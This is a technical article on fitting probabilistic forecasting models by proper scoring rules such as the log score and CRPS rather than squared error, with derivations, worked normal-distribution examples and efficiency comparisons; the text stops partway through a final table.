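# Fitting Forecasting Models by Proper Scoring Rules Instead of Squared Error

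## Squared error, probabilistic forecasts and scoring rules

A forecasting model uses information available today to predict an outcome that nobody has observed yet, such as tomorrow's temperature, next quarter's sales or whether a borrower defaults. The simplest forecast is a single number. A probabilistic model instead gives a forecast distribution, which spreads probability over all the values the outcome could take. For example, a temperature forecast might be a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 18 degrees and a standard deviation of 2. For an event that either happens or does not, the forecast distribution is fully described by one probability. The reason to forecast a distribution, according to Ziegel's lecture slides *Proper scoring rules*, is that a single best guess does not quantify uncertainty.

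Nearly all such models have parameters, and fitting a model means using past data to set their values. The usual method is to choose a penalty that compares each forecast with the outcome, then search for the parameter values that minimize the average penalty over the training data. The textbook choice is squared error, the squared difference between the forecast number and the outcome. Squared error is also a common measure for evaluating finished forecasts. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2011) lists it among the measures that businesses reported using in surveys from 1982 to 2007. Maximum likelihood, the standard method of classical statistics, picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. More recently, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have also fitted models with other proper scoring rules, the family to which the likelihood belongs.

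### Why squared error rewards only the mean

Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, proves the point in a few lines. Suppose the outcome y comes from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the forecast distribution has mean m. Split the error into two parts, y − m = (y − μ) + (μ − m), square it, and average over all the outcomes that could occur. The cross term drops out, because y − μ averages to zero, and what remains is

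average squared error = σ² + (μ − m)².

The variance σ² depends only on the outcome, so no forecaster can change it. The other term is smallest when m equals μ. The formula does not include the forecast distribution's width, skew or tails. A normal forecast with the right mean therefore gets the same penalty whether its standard deviation is 0.1 or 100, so squared error cannot be used to choose between them when fitting a model.

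Squared error is one of infinitely many penalties whose average is lowest when the forecast is the true mean. Krüger and Ziegel (2019) recall this result, due to Savage (1971), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*. Another such penalty, for counts, is m − y log m, where m is the forecast and y is the observed count. It comes from the Poisson likelihood.

A small simulation in Lindgren's notes shows how much squared error can miss. Lindgren generated 20 observations whose mean and variance both change with a predictor, then fitted one model that lets the variance change and another that holds it constant. On 2,000 new observations, the constant-variance model had an average squared error of 7.39, about 6% higher than the other model's 6.99. Under a score that also uses the forecast variance (for normal forecasts, twice the log score defined below, up to a constant), the constant-variance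 model averaged 4.82 and the other 1.51. The new observations reached well beyond the range of the training data, which probably makes the constant-variance model look worse than it would in ordinary use.

### Proper and strictly proper scoring rules

The fit can determine the rest of the distribution only if the penalty depends on it. A scoring rule is a function S(F, y) that assigns a penalty to a forecast distribution F once the outcome y has occurred, so lower scores are better. Some authors treat scores as rewards, which reverses the sign of the formulas below.

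Write S(F, G) for the average penalty of the forecast F when the outcomes really come from the distribution G. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if

S(G, G) ≤ S(F, G) for every F and G,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. Under a proper rule, in other words, no forecast does better on average than the true distribution. Strict propriety adds that every other forecast does worse.

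The requirement grew out of a practical complaint by Brier (1950), who wrote at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster may end up "hedging" or "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to analyse the weather. Plausible penalties can encourage this. Lindgren's example penalises both error and vagueness by adding the forecast's own variance s² to the squared error, giving (y − m)² + s². Its average is σ² + (μ − m)² + s², which is lowest at s = 0, so the forecaster's best strategy is to claim complete certainty.

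Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, endorse the view that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In Lindgren's illustration, it should rain on 70% of the days that had a 70% rain forecast. Sharpness is the narrowness of the forecast distributions, which one can measure without looking at the outcomes. Someone who quotes the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but not sharp. Brier's paper gives an example of forecasts that were sharp but poorly calibrated. In a series of 85 forecasts, rain fell on only about half of the occasions to which the forecaster had given a probability of 80% or more.

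A proper scoring rule measures a forecast's calibration and its ability to tell one occasion from another in a single number. Waghmare and Ziegel show how to split the average score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for telling occasions apart, and a remainder that reflects how uncertain the outcome is in the first place.

### The formulas

The **log score** is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the outcome or, for a continuous quantity, of the probability density f at the outcome:

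log score = −log f(y).

Likelihoods of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add, and minimising the average log score over the training data is the same as maximum likelihood. The score is strictly proper. It depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome y. Matheson and Winkler (1973), in *The Elicitation of Continuous Probability Distributions*, thought this a defect because a forecast gets no credit for probability placed near the outcome but not on it.

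The **Brier score** applies to yes-or-no events. With p the forecast probability, and y equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not,

Brier score = (p − y)².

Brier's original formula adds the squared differences for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles the result and makes 2 the worst possible score. On that scale, ten actual rain forecasts in the paper averaged 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

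The **continuous ranked probability score (CRPS)** extends the Brier score to numerical outcomes. Matheson and Winkler built it in two steps. Pick a threshold x and ask whether the outcome will be at or below it. This is a yes-or-no event, and the forecast distribution already contains a probability for it, the value F(x) of the cumulative distribution function. Score that probability with the Brier score. The result depends on the arbitrary choice of x, so add up (integrate) the scores over all thresholds:

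CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

where 1{y ≤ x} is a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to interpret. If X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution and E denotes an average over such draws,

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance between a draw from the forecast and the outcome. The second term subtracts half the average distance between two independent draws from the forecast, which reduces the penalty for a spread-out forecast. The CRPS is in the same units as the outcome, and it equals the absolute error when the forecast puts all its probability on one value. It is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean.

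The **energy score** does the same for several outcomes forecast jointly, such as rainfall in two cities. It replaces the absolute difference by the ordinary straight-line distance ‖·‖ between vectors, raised to a power β between 0 and 2:

energy score = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β.

With a single outcome and β = 1, the energy score is the CRPS. It is also strictly proper, provided the average of ‖X‖^β is finite.

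### Where squared error fits in

It would be a mistake to call squared error improper. Computed from the mean of the forecast distribution, (m − y)² is a scoring rule, and the derivation above shows that the true distribution achieves its lowest average. So does every other distribution with the same mean, which is why the rule is proper without being strictly proper. In fact squared error sits right at the edge of the energy score family. Setting β = 2 for a single outcome gives E(X − y)² = (m − y)² + s² for the first term and s² for the second. The forecast variance cancels and squared error is left. (Lindgren's improper score is the first term without the second.)

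Waghmare and Ziegel note that squared error becomes strictly proper when the candidate distributions differ only in location, with the shape and width already fixed, because the mean then identifies the distribution.

Squared error can also be maximum likelihood in disguise. For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s,

log score = ½ log(2π) + log s + (y − m)² / (2s²).

If s is the same for every observation, only the last term depends on m, and the parameters of the mean that minimise the average log score are those that minimise squared error, whatever the value of s. Least squares and maximum likelihood therefore fit the same mean, although maximum likelihood also estimates s, which squared error ignores. When s varies from case to case, the two methods fit different means, because the likelihood gives less weight to errors where the forecast standard deviation is large.

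For yes-or-no events, squared error is a strictly proper scoring rule. The mean of an outcome coded 0 or 1 is the probability of a 1, so squared error on the forecast probability p is the Brier score. If the true probability is q, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which has its only minimum at p = q. Since p specifies the whole distribution, the objection that squared error evaluates only the mean applies to forecasts of temperatures and prices, but not to forecasts of whether it will rain.

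### A worked example

Take two normal forecasts with mean 0, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with standard deviation 3, and suppose the outcome is 3. Both means miss by 3, so the squared error is 9 for each. Under the narrow forecast, though, the outcome lies three standard deviations out, while under the wide one it is an unremarkable value. The normal formula above gives the log scores. For the CRPS, Gneiting and Raftery derive a closed form which, with the sign reversed so that lower is better, reads

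CRPS = s [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ], with z = (y − m)/s,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The table adds the scores the same forecasts would get if the outcome were 0.

| Score | Outcome 3, s.d. 1 | Outcome 3, s.d. 3 | Outcome 0, s.d. 1 | Outcome 0, s.d. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Log score | 5.42 | 2.52 | 0.92 | 2.02 |
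| CRPS | 2.44 | 1.81 | 0.23 | 0.70 |

The distance form of the CRPS shows why the wide forecast scores better when the outcome is 3. Its draws lie further from the outcome on average, 3.50 against 3.00 for the narrow forecast, but the CRPS subtracts 1.69 for its spread and only 0.56 for the narrow one's, so its score is lower. When the outcome is 0, the narrow forecast scores better under both rules. Over many outcomes, the average score is lowest when the stated width matches the real one.

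### From judging forecasters to fitting models

The early literature on scoring rules was mostly about probability estimates made by people. Brier wanted a score that gave weather forecasters no incentive to be dishonest. The log score dates from a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, reprinted as Good (1992), *Rational Decisions*, which proposed a way to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately. The work on continuous outcomes, published as Matheson and Winkler (1976), *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*, was also about questioning experts.

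Replace the expert by a model with parameters θ, and the same rules become a way of fitting. Minimum score estimation chooses the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ S(F_θ, yᵢ),

the average score of the model's forecasts over n training observations. Gneiting and Raftery (2004) already proposed strictly proper scores as loss functions for estimation in the first version of their report, which became a journal article in 2007. They called the method optimum score estimation. They did not claim the underlying mathematics as new: statisticians had studied it since the 1960s as "minimum contrast estimation", and maximum likelihood is the special case with the log score. Dawid (2007), in *The geometry of proper scoring rules*, describes the method as minimising a divergence, a measure of discrepancy, between the data and the model, with the scoring rule supplying the measure.

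Gneiting and Raftery liked that one can adapt the scoring rule to the problem at hand. This raises the question of whether to fit a model by the score that others will use to judge it. For example, should a weather service that reports the CRPS of its forecasts also minimise the CRPS in training? There is some reason to do so, because real models are approximations and, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with unlimited data. But a classical result shows that maximum likelihood makes the best use of large samples when the model is right, whatever score is used afterwards.

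The choice of scoring rule can matter a good deal even when only one parameter is fitted. Gneiting and Raftery took 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, each made by an ensemble of five runs of a weather model. They centred a normal distribution on the average of the five runs and set its standard deviation to r times that of the runs. Squared error cannot be used to choose r, because r does not affect the mean. Minimising the CRPS gave r = 1.62, and minimising the log score gave r = 2.41, which makes the forecast distribution almost 50% wider. Gneiting and Raftery attributed the higher value to cases where the five runs nearly coincided, in which the log score penalises a miss severely unless r is large. They also checked how often the outcome fell inside the forecast intervals. The 50% intervals had the right coverage at r = 1.78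 and the 90% intervals at r = 2.11, so on this data set the CRPS fit was too narrow by both checks and the log score fit was too wide.

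## Theory: what the fitted model converges to

Gneiting and Raftery got a much wider distribution for the pressure forecasts with the log score than with the CRPS. Both rules are strictly proper, and with enough data every strictly proper rule leads to the true parameter value, if there is one. Such a large gap across thousands of forecasts therefore suggests that no value of the spread parameter r was right. The theory of minimum score estimation explains why different rules agree when the model is correctly specified, and identifies the parameter value each rule leads to when the model is wrong.

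### Why minimising a proper score works

Suppose that the outcomes are independent draws from a distribution G, and that the model F_θ equals G at some parameter value θ₀. The fit minimises the average score over n training outcomes. By the law of large numbers, this average approaches the expected score S(F_θ, G) for each θ as n grows. Under a strictly proper rule, the expected score is lowest at θ₀ and higher at every θ that gives a different distribution. The fitted parameter therefore converges to θ₀ under fairly mild conditions, which means that the estimate is consistent.

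Under squared error, the limiting loss for a normal model does not depend on the model's standard deviation, so more data will not help to determine that parameter.

Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, put the argument in terms of gradients, which is closer to what an optimiser computes. At the fitted value, the gradients of the individual scores add up to zero:

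Σ ∇S(F_θ, yᵢ) = 0,

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ. The expected score has its minimum at θ₀, so its slope there is zero. If one may swap the order of averaging and differentiating, which is a smoothness condition, it follows that

E[∇S(F_θ, Y)] = 0 at θ = θ₀.

Each outcome pushes the parameter up or down, and at the true value these pushes average to zero. An equation with this property is called an unbiased estimating equation. The estimate itself can still be biased in small samples. For example, when the mean is also unknown, the maximum likelihood estimate of a normal variance is on average (n − 1)/n times the true variance, although its estimating equation is unbiased.

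The scoring rule must be proper here. For example, the derivative of the improper rule (y − m)² + s² with respect to s is 2s for every outcome y, so its average is not zero when s equals a true standard deviation above zero.

Dawid and colleagues value the result for its generality. A statistician can choose the scoring rule before knowing anything about the model, and the rule then gives an unbiased estimating equation for every model, as the likelihood does.

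### Forecasts that depend on covariates

Most forecasting models use covariates x, such as the output of a weather model or a borrower's income, and issue a different distribution for each x. The fit should then recover the conditional distribution of the outcome given x. Waghmare and Ziegel present a theorem, which they credit to earlier work, identifying the losses that can do this. Suppose a forecaster may choose any distribution at each x, and the score is averaged over both covariates and outcomes. The scoring rule is strictly proper if and only if, for every joint distribution of covariates and outcomes, the true conditional distributions uniquely minimize this average, except on a set of x values with total probability zero.

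If the rule is strictly proper, the true conditional distribution has the lowest expected score at each x, so it also has the lowest average over all x. Conversely, when the covariate never varies, the statement is just the definition of strict propriety, so it fails in at least this case for any rule that is not strictly proper. Such a rule may still identify the true distribution within a restricted model, as squared error does when the distributions differ only in location.

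Squared error likewise recovers conditional means, because the average of (Y − m(x))² is lowest when m(x) is the mean of the outcome given x. The only other losses that do this in general are the related ones that Savage described. Squared error has an advantage for anyone who needs only the mean, because least squares converges to the right conditional mean as long as the formula for the mean is right, even if the errors are skewed or their variance changes with x. The guarantee for fitting a whole distribution requires more of the model to be right.

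Consistency also needs conditions on the data and the model. Many proofs treat the covariates as random draws, but in practice they are often fixed, as when the covariate is time or the setting of an experiment. The outcomes then come from different distributions, and the usual law of large numbers for identically distributed data does not apply. Bücher, Segers and Staud (2025), in *Consistency of M-estimators for non-identically distributed data*, prove consistency for this case with any strictly proper rule. Besides independent outcomes, a correctly specified model and some technical continuity requirements on the score, their main conditions are:

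- The covariate values approach a fixed distribution as the data accumulate. Evenly spaced points on an interval do so.
- The set of allowed parameter values is compact (for ordinary numerical parameters, closed and bounded), and the forecast distribution varies continuously with the parameters and the covariates.
- Any wrong parameter value gives a wrong forecast distribution for a non-negligible share of the covariate values. Otherwise the data could not distinguish it from the true one.
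- The scores do not have overly heavy tails.

For the CRPS, the last condition holds if the forecast distributions have bounded moments of some order above 2. An order above 1 is enough for a weaker form of convergence, in which the probability of a large error goes to zero. The log score is harder to handle because it can be infinite. For example, the generalised extreme value distribution, a common model for yearly maxima, has an endpoint that depends on its parameters, so some parameter values give zero density to an observed outcome. Bücher and colleagues' theorem allows infinite scores, and it covers this distribution as long as the shape parameter stays above −1 and the covariates lie in a compact set.

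Consistency also does not require an exact minimum. The estimate is consistent if its average score on the training data is, in the limit, no worse than the true parameter's. This helps in practice because numerical optimisers stop when they are close enough to the minimum.

### When no parameter value is right

Real outcomes rarely follow a normal distribution, or any other convenient family, exactly. The average score still converges to the expected score S(F_θ, G), but no θ now gives G. To see where the minimum lies, subtract the expected score of the true distribution:

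d(F_θ, G) = S(F_θ, G) − S(G, G).

A scoring rule's divergence is the expected score of the forecast distribution minus S(G, G), the expected score of the true distribution G. It is never negative, and under a strictly proper rule it is zero only if the forecast distribution is the true one. S(G, G) does not depend on θ, so minimising the expected score also minimises the divergence. The θ with the smallest divergence is the target parameter. Dawid and colleagues show that the estimate converges to it, and that the score's gradient has mean zero there, whether or not the model is correct.

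For the log score, the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

d(F, G) = ∫ g(y) log( g(y) / f(y) ) dy,

where f and g are the densities of F and G. The divergence of the CRPS follows from the expected Brier score, which at a threshold x is (F(x) − G(x))² + G(x)(1 − G(x)). Integrating over x gives the expected CRPS. Its second part does not depend on the forecast, which leaves

d(F, G) = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx.

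The Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the ratio of the densities, so it becomes large, or even infinite, if the forecast gives almost no density to a region where outcomes occur. The CRPS divergence depends instead on differences between cumulative probabilities. In the far tails, both probabilities are close to 0 or both are close to 1, so even a thousandfold error in the chance of a rare event may barely change it.

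With covariates, a misspecified model has to trade errors at one x against errors at another, and scoring rules differ in how they weight those errors. Waghmare and Ziegel cite a finding by Bolin and Wallin that the CRPS gives extra weight to observations from widely dispersed distributions. It does so because it is in the units of the outcome. If temperatures vary ten times as much in one town as in another, forecasts that are equally wrong relative to each town's spread have ten times the CRPS divergence in the first town, but the same Kullback-Leibler divergence in both.

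Sources differ on how seriously to take the target parameter when the model is wrong. *The Statistical Compass* (2026), which uses the older name "pseudo-true parameter" for the value that maximum likelihood converges to, insists that this value is what the procedure actually estimates and "not a consolation prize". Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, are more sceptical because such values often differ from the quantities that economists want to know. They also find that, in a linear problem, Bayesian decision-makers' beliefs settle on the pseudo-true value only under special priors, and that small changes to those priors undo the result. Their warning matters most when a parameter has a meaning of its own, such as the effect of a price on demand. A forecaster who cares only about the forecasts has a better reason to accept the target parameter, since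 it gives the best forecasts the model can make under the chosen score.

### The gradients for a normal forecast

For a normal forecast with mean m and standard deviation s, one can see exactly how the two rules come to different targets. The starting point is the closed form of the CRPS from the earlier example, which *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) derives from the distance form. With z again the standardised error (y − m)/s, a draw X from the forecast is m + sZ, where Z is standard normal, and integrating separately below and above z gives

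E|X − y| = s E|Z − z| = s [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) ].

The difference between two independent draws is normal with standard deviation s√2, so E|X − X′| = 2s/√π. Subtracting half of this leaves

CRPS = s B(z), with B(z) = z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π.

Now differentiate. Since the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z), two terms cancel and B′(z) = 2Φ(z) − 1. The chain rule then gives

- for the mean: s · B′(z) · (−1/s) = 1 − 2Φ(z);
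- for the standard deviation: B(z) − z B′(z) = 2φ(z) − 1/√π.

The corresponding derivatives of the log score are −z/s and (1 − z²)/s.

The CRPS gradients average to zero when the forecast is right. In that case Φ(z) is uniform on [0, 1], so its mean is ½ and the first gradient averages to zero. The mean of φ(z) is 1/(2√π), so the second does too.

When the forecast is wrong, likelihood and the CRPS can lead to different values of m. Maximizing likelihood with a single standard deviation for all cases makes the errors average to zero, so m is the ordinary mean, as under squared error. Minimizing the CRPS makes Φ(z) average to ½. If s is very small, Φ(z) is close to 0 or 1 for nearly every outcome, so m is close to the median. If s is very large, Φ(z) is almost linear in the error, so m is close to the mean.

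The choice of scoring rule can matter when the data are skewed. If daily demand follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and median 0.69, a normal model fitted by likelihood converges to mean 1 and standard deviation 1, while one fitted by CRPS converges to mean 0.85 and standard deviation 0.79. A forecast of total demand over many days depends on the mean, so the CRPS fit would make it 15% too low.

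For the standard deviation, consider a single error e with the mean held fixed. Camporeale, Chu and colleagues (2018), in *On the generation of probabilistic forecasts from deterministic models*, met this case when they attached uncertainties to space-weather models that output only one number. Setting 2φ(z) equal to 1/√π gives exp(−z²/2) = 1/√2, so z² = ln 2 and

s = |e| / √(ln 2) ≈ 1.20 |e|.

Camporeale and Carè (2020), in *Estimation of Accurate and Calibrated Uncertainties in Deterministic models*, compare this with likelihood, for which 1 − z² = 0 gives s = |e|. They conclude that if every observation gets its own standard deviation, minimising the CRPS places every outcome 0.83 standard deviations from the forecast mean, and minimising the log score places every outcome one standard deviation away. Neither pattern matches the normal distribution that calibrated forecasts would produce.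 In a simulation with 1,000 points, they moved correct variances step by step towards the squared errors, and the log score improved while calibration got worse. To correct this, they add a separate penalty for miscalibration.

A fit with one parameter per observation involves no averaging, so it would be unfair to read this as a defect of proper scores in general.

The guarantees above apply when many observations share a few parameters. The simulation shows overfitting, because the average score on the training data fell but the expected score on new data would have risen.

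### A worked example: a normal model for contaminated data

With heavy-tailed data, fitting by the CRPS gives narrower forecasts than fitting by likelihood, the opposite of the single-error result. Suppose that 90% of outcomes come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 10% from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The forecaster does not know this and fits a single normal distribution with mean 0, so the only parameter is s.

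Maximizing likelihood sets s² to the average squared outcome, which is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 25 = 3.4, so s = 1.84. The wide 10% of the data contributes nearly three quarters of that average.

For the CRPS, start with outcomes from one normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. The difference between a forecast draw and an outcome is normal with variance s² + τ², and the expected CRPS is

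√(2/π) · √(s² + τ²) − s/√π.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) gives the general version for two normals with different means. Averaging over the two groups and setting the derivative to zero gives

√2 · s · [ 0.9/√(s² + 1) + 0.1/√(s² + 25) ] = 1,

which has the solution s = 1.17. The table compares the two fits with the true distribution.

| | Likelihood fit | CRPS fit | True distribution |
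|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation s | 1.84 | 1.17 | – |
| Expected log score | 2.03 | 2.32 | 1.74 |
| Expected CRPS | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.851 |
| Outcomes inside the 50% interval | 73% | 53% | 50% |
| Outcomes inside the 99% interval | 97% | 94% | 99% |
| Stated chance of an outcome beyond ±5 | 0.67% | 0.002% | 3.2% |

Each fit is better on its own score. The values of s are so far apart because an outcome's contribution to the gradient in s grows with the square of the error in the log score, but stays between −0.56 and 0.23 in the CRPS. At s = 1.17, an outcome of 50 therefore has almost the same effect on the CRPS fit as an outcome of 5.

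Which forecast is more useful depends on the question. The CRPS fit describes ordinary outcomes well, and its 50% interval is nearly right. But it puts the chance of an outcome beyond ±5 at about 1 in 50,000, when the true chance is about 1 in 30. The likelihood fit understates that chance by a factor of five, compared with more than a thousand for the CRPS fit, but its 50% interval is much too wide. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) note in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that minimising a proper score does not guarantee calibration when the model is misspecified, and that CRPS fits are well known to tend to be less dispersed than likelihood fits. We would expect this tendency if forecast errors usually have heavier tails than the model. With lighter tails the order reverses. For example, when outcomes are spread evenly over an interval, the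 CRPS gives a normal model a standard deviation about 11% larger than likelihood does.

Replacing the normal with the true mixture also helps. It lowers the log score by 0.29 compared with the likelihood fit, about as much as the likelihood fit improves on the CRPS fit. It improves the CRPS by only 0.004 compared with the CRPS fit.

### The argument for training on the evaluation score

A scoring rule's target parameter minimizes the expected score within the model. A fit under a different rule converges to that rule's target, where the expected score under the first rule is equal or higher. So with unlimited data, a forecaster judged by the CRPS should train on the CRPS, and one judged by the log score should use maximum likelihood. In the contaminated example, training on the wrong score raises the CRPS by 4% or the log score by 0.29. If the model is correctly specified, all strictly proper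 rules share one target, so matching the training score to the evaluation score brings no improvement in the limit.

The argument assumes that future data resemble the training data. Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, states that the fitted parameter gives the best expected score for a forecaster who believes the next outcome will follow the distribution of the past ones. If the contamination disappears after training and every new outcome comes from the narrow group, the expected log score is 1.44 for the CRPS fit and 1.68 for the likelihood fit, so the likelihood fit does worse on the score it was trained on. This happens whenever the wide group makes up less than about 4.5% of outcomes. The likelihood fit also has the better CRPS once the wide group exceeds about 22.5%. Between these limits, each fit does better on its own score, so in this example training on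 the evaluation score still works best after a moderate change in the data, but not always after a large one.

A change in the distribution of the covariates can have the same effect. A straight line fitted to a curved relationship depends on where the training points lie, so the best line for summer may be poor for winter. A correctly specified model does not have this problem, because the same parameter value is best at every x.

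Matching the fitting score to the evaluation score also assumes that the evaluation score reflects what users need. The CRPS fit would serve an insurer who pays out when outcomes pass ±5 badly, even if the contract with the forecaster specified the CRPS. The argument also compares the targets that estimates converge to as the sample grows. With a limited sample, fitting by the evaluation score can give worse forecasts despite having the better target, if its estimates vary too much from one sample to the next.

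## Theory: how precise the estimates are and how outliers move them

The scoring rule affects the typical size of the random error in a parameter estimate from n observations. For a normal forecast, fitting by the CRPS instead of likelihood reduces precision only slightly when all cases are equally noisy, but more when some are much noisier than others. However, outliers affect the CRPS fit far less.

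### The sandwich variance

Take a single parameter θ with target value θ*, and let g(y, θ) be the derivative of the score with respect to θ. At the estimate θ̂, these derivatives average to zero over the training data. Close to θ* their average is roughly a straight line in θ, so

0 ≈ (average of g at θ*) + K (θ̂ − θ*),

where K is the expected slope of g, in other words the average curvature of the score. Let J be the variance of g at θ* for a single outcome. The average over n independent outcomes then has variance J/n, and solving for θ̂ gives

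variance of θ̂ ≈ J / (nK²).

So the estimate is more precise when the gradient varies little from one outcome to the next and when the score curves steeply around its minimum. With several parameters, J and K are matrices, and Dawid and colleagues give the general form of the variance as K⁻¹J(K⁻¹)ᵀ, divided by n when J and K refer to a single outcome. This is usually called the sandwich variance, with K as the "bread" and J as the "meat". *CRPS M-estimation for max-stable models* (2013) derives both matrices for the CRPS and gives conditions under which CRPS estimates are approximately normal in large samples. The main conditions are that different parameter values give different distributions and that the expected score has non-zero curvature at its minimum.

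Kim (2017), in *A new estimation for probability distributions using $L_2$ optimization*, reaches a similar result using minimum distance estimation, an older approach. Kim chooses a distribution's location and scale to minimise the integrated squared difference between its cumulative distribution function and that of the data. By the earlier formula for the CRPS divergence, this gives the same estimate as minimising the average CRPS.

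### Why likelihood is the most precise when the model is right

Write ℓ for the derivative of log f_θ(y) with respect to θ. In a correctly specified model, the gradient of any proper score averages to zero at the true parameter value, whichever value that is:

∫ g(y, θ) f_θ(y) dy = 0 for every θ.

The derivative of f_θ is f_θ times ℓ, so differentiating both sides with respect to θ by the product rule gives K + E[gℓ] = 0, or K = −E[gℓ]. For the log score, g = −ℓ, so K = E[ℓ²], which is also J. Their common value is the Fisher information I, and the sandwich variance simplifies to 1/(nI). No unbiased estimate can have a smaller variance than this, by the Cramér-Rao inequality stated in *Statistical Inference* (2016).

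For other scores J and K generally differ. Substituting K = −E[gℓ] into the sandwich gives

variance of θ̂ ≈ 1 / (nIρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the score's gradient and the likelihood's. The relative efficiency of the estimate, meaning the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate divided by its own, is therefore ρ². Squared error loses nothing when it estimates the mean of a normal distribution with constant variance, because its gradient is proportional to the likelihood's.

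The derivation assumes that the model is right. If the model is wrong, J and K can differ even for the log score, and standard errors based on the Fisher information can be badly off. In the earlier example of a normal model fitted to contaminated data, the fitted standard deviation converges to 1.84 under likelihood and 1.17 under the CRPS. With 500 observations, the Fisher information gives a standard error of 0.06 for the likelihood estimate, but the sandwich formula gives 0.16. The CRPS estimate has a standard error of 0.05. Likelihood is the most precise method when the model is correct, but it can easily lose that advantage when the data have heavier tails than the model allows.

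### Standard errors and tests

One estimates J by averaging the squared gradients over the training data, and K by averaging the second derivatives, both at the fitted parameters. In a time series, J must also include the covariances between gradients on different days. The standard errors computed from J and K give the usual intervals, which extend about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

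Likelihood-ratio tests need more care. With one parameter, the standard 95% interval contains every value of θ for which twice the drop in log-likelihood from its maximum is below 3.84, a cut-off from the chi-squared distribution. If the rise in total CRPS replaces the drop in log-likelihood, the interval's coverage depends on the units of measurement, because the CRPS is in the units of the outcome and the cut-off has no units. For example, suppose that measurements in centimetres have a known standard deviation of 1 and only the mean is unknown. The "95%" interval would contain the true mean about 99% of the time, but only 58% of the time if the same data were converted to millimetres.

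With one parameter, dividing the statistic by J/K solves the problem. In this example J/K is 0.59 times the standard deviation, so the units cancel. With several parameters, the uncorrected statistic behaves like a weighted sum of independent chi-squared variables, with the eigenvalues of JK⁻¹ as weights. Dawid and colleagues describe two corrections. One divides by the average weight, which corrects only the mean of the distribution, and the other uses a data-dependent factor that restores the full chi-squared limit. Bayesian methods have the same difficulty. In *Objective Bayesian inference with proper scoring rules*, Giummolè, Mameli and colleagues (2019) replace the log-likelihood in Bayes' formula with minus the total score, and must rescale the parameter around its estimate to give the posterior the right width.

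This theory relies on large samples. Dawid and colleagues simulated 30 observations of ten equally correlated normal variables and estimated the correlation with a robust score described below. Nominal 90% intervals based on the sandwich standard error contained the true value in all 5,000 repetitions, so they were far too wide. Intervals from the corrected ratio statistic contained it in 79% to 89% of repetitions, depending on the score's tuning constant.

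### What the CRPS costs for a normal forecast

The gradients from the previous section are enough to calculate the efficiency of the CRPS. For the mean, the gradient is 1 − 2Φ(z). In a correct model Φ(z) is uniform on [0, 1] and has variance 1/12, so J = 4/12 = 1/3. The slope of the gradient is 2φ(z)/σ, which averages to K = 1/(σ√π). Therefore

variance of the estimated mean ≈ (π/3) σ²/n ≈ 1.047 σ²/n.

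Likelihood achieves σ²/n, so the relative efficiency is 3/π, or about 0.955. The sample median has variance (π/2)σ²/n and an efficiency of only 0.64.

For the standard deviation, the gradient is 2φ(z) − 1/√π. Its variance is J = (2/√3 − 1)/π ≈ 0.049, and K = 1/(2σ√π), which gives

variance of the estimated standard deviation ≈ 4(2/√3 − 1) σ²/n ≈ 0.619 σ²/n.

The maximum likelihood estimate of the standard deviation has variance 0.5σ²/n, so the efficiency of the CRPS estimate is about 0.81. To match the precision of maximum likelihood, a CRPS fit needs about 5% more data for the mean and 24% more for the standard deviation. The loss is greater for the standard deviation because large errors carry much of the information about the spread, and the CRPS gradient is nearly the same for an error of three standard deviations as for one of four.

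These differences barely affect the forecasts. The expected score is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so estimation error raises it by about half the curvature times the variance, summed over the parameters. With 500 observations, the expected CRPS exceeds its minimum of 0.564σ by about 0.00077σ after a CRPS fit and 0.00071σ after a likelihood fit. The expected log score exceeds its minimum by 0.0023 after a CRPS fit and 0.0020 after a likelihood fit. In the contaminated example, choosing the CRPS target instead of the likelihood target raised the expected log score by 0.29. For a normal model with a few hundred observations, efficiency is therefore a weak reason to prefer likelihood unless the model is almost exactly right or the noise is very uneven.

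### Unequal noise

Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, one with standard deviation 1 and the other with standard deviation 10. Each provides half the observations, and the forecaster knows both standard deviations, so only the common mean has to be estimated. The model is correct, so every method converges to the true mean, but the methods differ greatly in precision.

| Fit | Weight of a noisy observation relative to a precise one | Variance of the estimated mean × n |
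|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1 | 50.5 |
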